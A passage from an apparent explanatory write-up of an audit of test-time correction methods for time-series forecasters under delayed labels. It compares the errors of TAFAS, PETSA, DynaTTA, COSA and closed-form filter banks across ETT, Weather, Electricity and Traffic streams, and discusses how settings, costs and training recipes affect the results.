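| Least-squares bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

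### ETTm1, where every method helps

All four published methods lower the frozen model's error on ETTm1, although PETSA's gain is significant for only one of the three checkpoints. DynaTTA cuts the error by 60 per cent and beats the least-squares bank at d = 24, but ties with it at longer delays. The ELF-style mix is significantly better than all four published methods at every delay.

The frozen PatchTST is weak here. Repeating the previous day beats it, and also beats TAFAS, PETSA and COSA at this delay. The linear forecaster inside the ELF-style mix does not use the frozen forecast, and it does better alone (0.515) than in the mix, so replacing this PatchTST works better than correcting it.

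The gains also don't depend much on following drift. In a separate test on ETTm1, with a PatchTST that the researchers trained themselves, a filter that never forgets has an error of 0.656, compared with 0.647 for the best forgetting factor. A filter that can only rescale and shift the frozen forecast has an error of 1.127, hardly better than the frozen model's 1.138. The improvement therefore comes almost entirely from the filter's use of the latest value and the previous day's value, which suggests that the frozen network made poor use of information already in its input.

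Oddly, COSA's error on ETTm1 falls as the delay grows, from 1.024 at d = 24 to 0.901 at d = 48. Fentazi and colleagues found that with its default batches of about 25 forecasts, COSA made 1,951 updates on partly observed targets at d = 24 and none at longer delays, because the extra wait left no known values to use. Those partial updates apparently raised its error, which is consistent with the small and unreliable gains from partial labels in DSOF and Act-Now.

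### The other four streams

Outside ETTm1, the largest significant improvement of any published method over its own frozen model is TAFAS's 0.5 per cent on Traffic at d = 24. On the same dataset at d = 48 and d = 96, TAFAS is slightly but significantly worse than the frozen model. With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so the gain at d = 24 may not be real.

On each of the four streams, at least one published method is significantly worse than the frozen model at the shortest delay. On Electricity, all four methods are, and PETSA's error is 39 per cent higher than the frozen model's. This may be partly because PETSA's loss gives less weight to the very large errors that dominate the MSE on this stream.

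The closed-form correctors, which compute their weights by formula, do little harm on these three wide streams and sometimes help. The bank is about 7 per cent better than the frozen model on Weather at d = 48 and d = 96, and 1.5 to 1.8 per cent better on Traffic. On Electricity it ties with the frozen model at every delay, though only narrowly at d = 96.

### Longer delays on ETTh2

On ETTh2, repeating the last value beats the frozen model and every published method. Longer delays make most correctors worse. The next table shows the change in MSE relative to one frozen checkpoint, whose MSE is 1.236. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

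| Method | d = 24 | d = 48 | d = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | +0.011 | +0.026 | +0.020* |
| PETSA | +0.087* | +0.099* | +0.097* |
| DynaTTA | +0.132* | +0.207* | +0.215* |
| COSA, default settings | +0.294 | +0.527 | +0.760* |
| COSA, script settings | 0.000 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Least-squares bank | +0.078 | +0.155* | +0.354* |
| ELF-style mix | −0.200 | −0.149 | +0.008 |

COSA's increase of 0.294 at d = 24 is larger than DynaTTA's but not significant, because its interval (−0.07 to 0.86) includes zero. A few bad episodes produce most of the difference, so its true size is uncertain.

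The two COSA rows show how much the settings matter. Fentazi and colleagues used the code's defaults in their main tables, with 20 gradient steps per update. The released script uses three steps, batches of 48 and a context of ten numbers, which are the main choices in Im and Kwon's paper. With the script settings, COSA has no measurable effect on ETTh2 but still cuts this checkpoint's error on ETTm1 from 1.668 to 1.184. COSA's harm on ETTh2 therefore comes more from the default settings than from its design.

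### Why choosing the best past performer fails

An alternative to the median is to use the filter with the smallest total error so far. Fentazi and colleagues tried this on their DLinear backbone at d = 24, along with a version that gives recent errors more weight.

| Rule | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 86.10 | 1.40 |
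| Best single filter, chosen in hindsight | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 5.66 | 0.59 |
| Smallest past error | 2.75 | 0.71 | 10.52 | 5.46 | 0.63 |
| Smallest past error, recent errors weighted more | 2.71 | 0.71 | 10.67 | 5.46 | 0.64 |
| Median | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 6.04 | 0.60 |

They attribute the failures on ETTh2 and Weather to selection lag. When a filter starts to go wrong, the first label that reveals the error arrives d steps later, and the rule keeps using the filter until then. A few such episodes with very large errors can dominate the MSE. Weighting recent errors more heavily cannot help, because the most recent errors have not arrived yet.

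Lag is probably only part of the explanation. On ETTm1, the rule's error matches that of the fastest-forgetting filter to four decimal places at every delay and with both backbones, so the rule apparently used that filter throughout. But at d = 24, this filter has the largest error of the six. A record of the filter's errors on real delayed forecasts would have ruled it out early.

The pattern would make sense if the record scores each new label with weights just trained on neighbouring labels, whose targets overlap with the new one's. This would be the filter's error under the leaky protocol, where the fastest-forgetting filter has the smallest error. If so, a rule that scored the forecasts actually issued might do better than this one.

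The median of the seven forecasts needs no record of past errors. It stays close to the sensible forecasts as long as most of the seven are sensible, however late the labels arrive. On Electricity, its error stayed at 6.04 although one filter's error reached 10,500. It fails when most filters are slightly wrong in the same direction. On ETTh2 with a well-trained backbone, the median follows the six adapting filters instead of the frozen forecast, which is the only good one.

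The ELF-style mix copes better there because the frozen forecast always keeps a share of the weight, which grows when the linear forecaster does badly. Fentazi and colleagues say that the mix therefore relies more on the frozen model as delays grow. The mix may also do better because the two forecasts make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel when averaged. At d = 96 on ETTh2, averaged over three checkpoints, the linear forecaster's error is 1.444 and the frozen model's is 1.373, so inverse-error weights based on these averages would be nearly equal. The mix's error is 1.333, lower than both.

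### Instability and cost

Gradient training was unreliable even for tiny linear correctors. Fentazi and colleagues trained correctors with 12 combinations of optimiser, learning rate and input on each of ten pairs of stream and backbone. Between three and eleven of the 12 diverged on every pair. Even the best of the 12, picked in hindsight, was significantly worse than the least-squares bank on six pairs, tied on three and better on one. Some least-squares filters also diverged on the two widest streams, but taking the median excluded their forecasts.

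The costs on the seven-channel ETT streams differ widely.

| Method | Time per update | Parameters adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares bank | 0.056 ms | 4,032 |
| ELF-style corrector | about 7 ms | 16,296 |
| TAFAS | 5 to 7 ms | 9,914 |
| PETSA | about 8 ms | 3,962 |
| COSA, default settings | 20 steps of about 28 ms | 5,047 |
| DynaTTA | 139 to 158 ms | 11,196 |

DynaTTA takes about 2,500 times as long per update as the bank, but it updates less often. Over the whole ETTm1 stream, it takes 438 seconds and the bank about 3, a ratio of 160. Both are fast enough for forecasts due every 15 minutes, but the difference matters when forecasting thousands of series or running the corrector on a small device.

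### The training recipe matters more than the corrector

Fentazi and colleagues trained PatchTST with their own recipe and with the one in the released code, using the same data, split and scaling. On Electricity, the frozen model's error was 119.6 with their recipe and 4.76 with the released one, a 25-fold difference. On ETTh2, the errors were 6.80 and 1.37. Their recipe did better on ETTm1, with an error of 1.14 against 1.52.

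Whether a corrector looks useful also depends on the training recipe. On Electricity, the bank reduces the badly trained model's error by 95 per cent, to 5.71, but leaves the well-trained model's error unchanged. With the corrector, the badly trained model is still worse than the well-trained model without one. A large gain over a frozen model may therefore only show that the frozen model was poorly trained.

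Correction can also change which backbone is best. On ETTm1, with the researchers' own recipe, a frozen PatchTST has lower error than a frozen DLinear (1.14 against 1.53), but with the bank attached, DLinear has the lower error (0.557 against 0.644).

### What the audit did not test

The published methods ran on only one deep backbone, PatchTST, and on an unusual split that leaves only a quarter of each stream for training. Three streams have one checkpoint each, and DynaTTA was too slow to run on Traffic. The researchers tried the released script's settings only on the two ETT streams, so COSA's poor result on Electricity might also depend on its defaults.

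The audit tested only a horizon of 24. TAFAS and COSA report their largest gains at H = 336 and H = 720, where partial labels help most because complete ones take so long to arrive. The audit is strong evidence that these correctors add little at short horizons, but it doesn't show whether the long-horizon gains would remain if labels were withheld until they would actually be available.

The test also did not include a periodically retrained model. On ETTm1, a corrector that never forgets old data does nearly as well as one that forgets, so retraining PatchTST on the growing history might have matched the correctors' gains.

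Fentazi and colleagues did not test PROCEED, Unmix Drift, or ORCA, a newer linear corrector for foundation models that trains on stored forecasts once their targets are complete.
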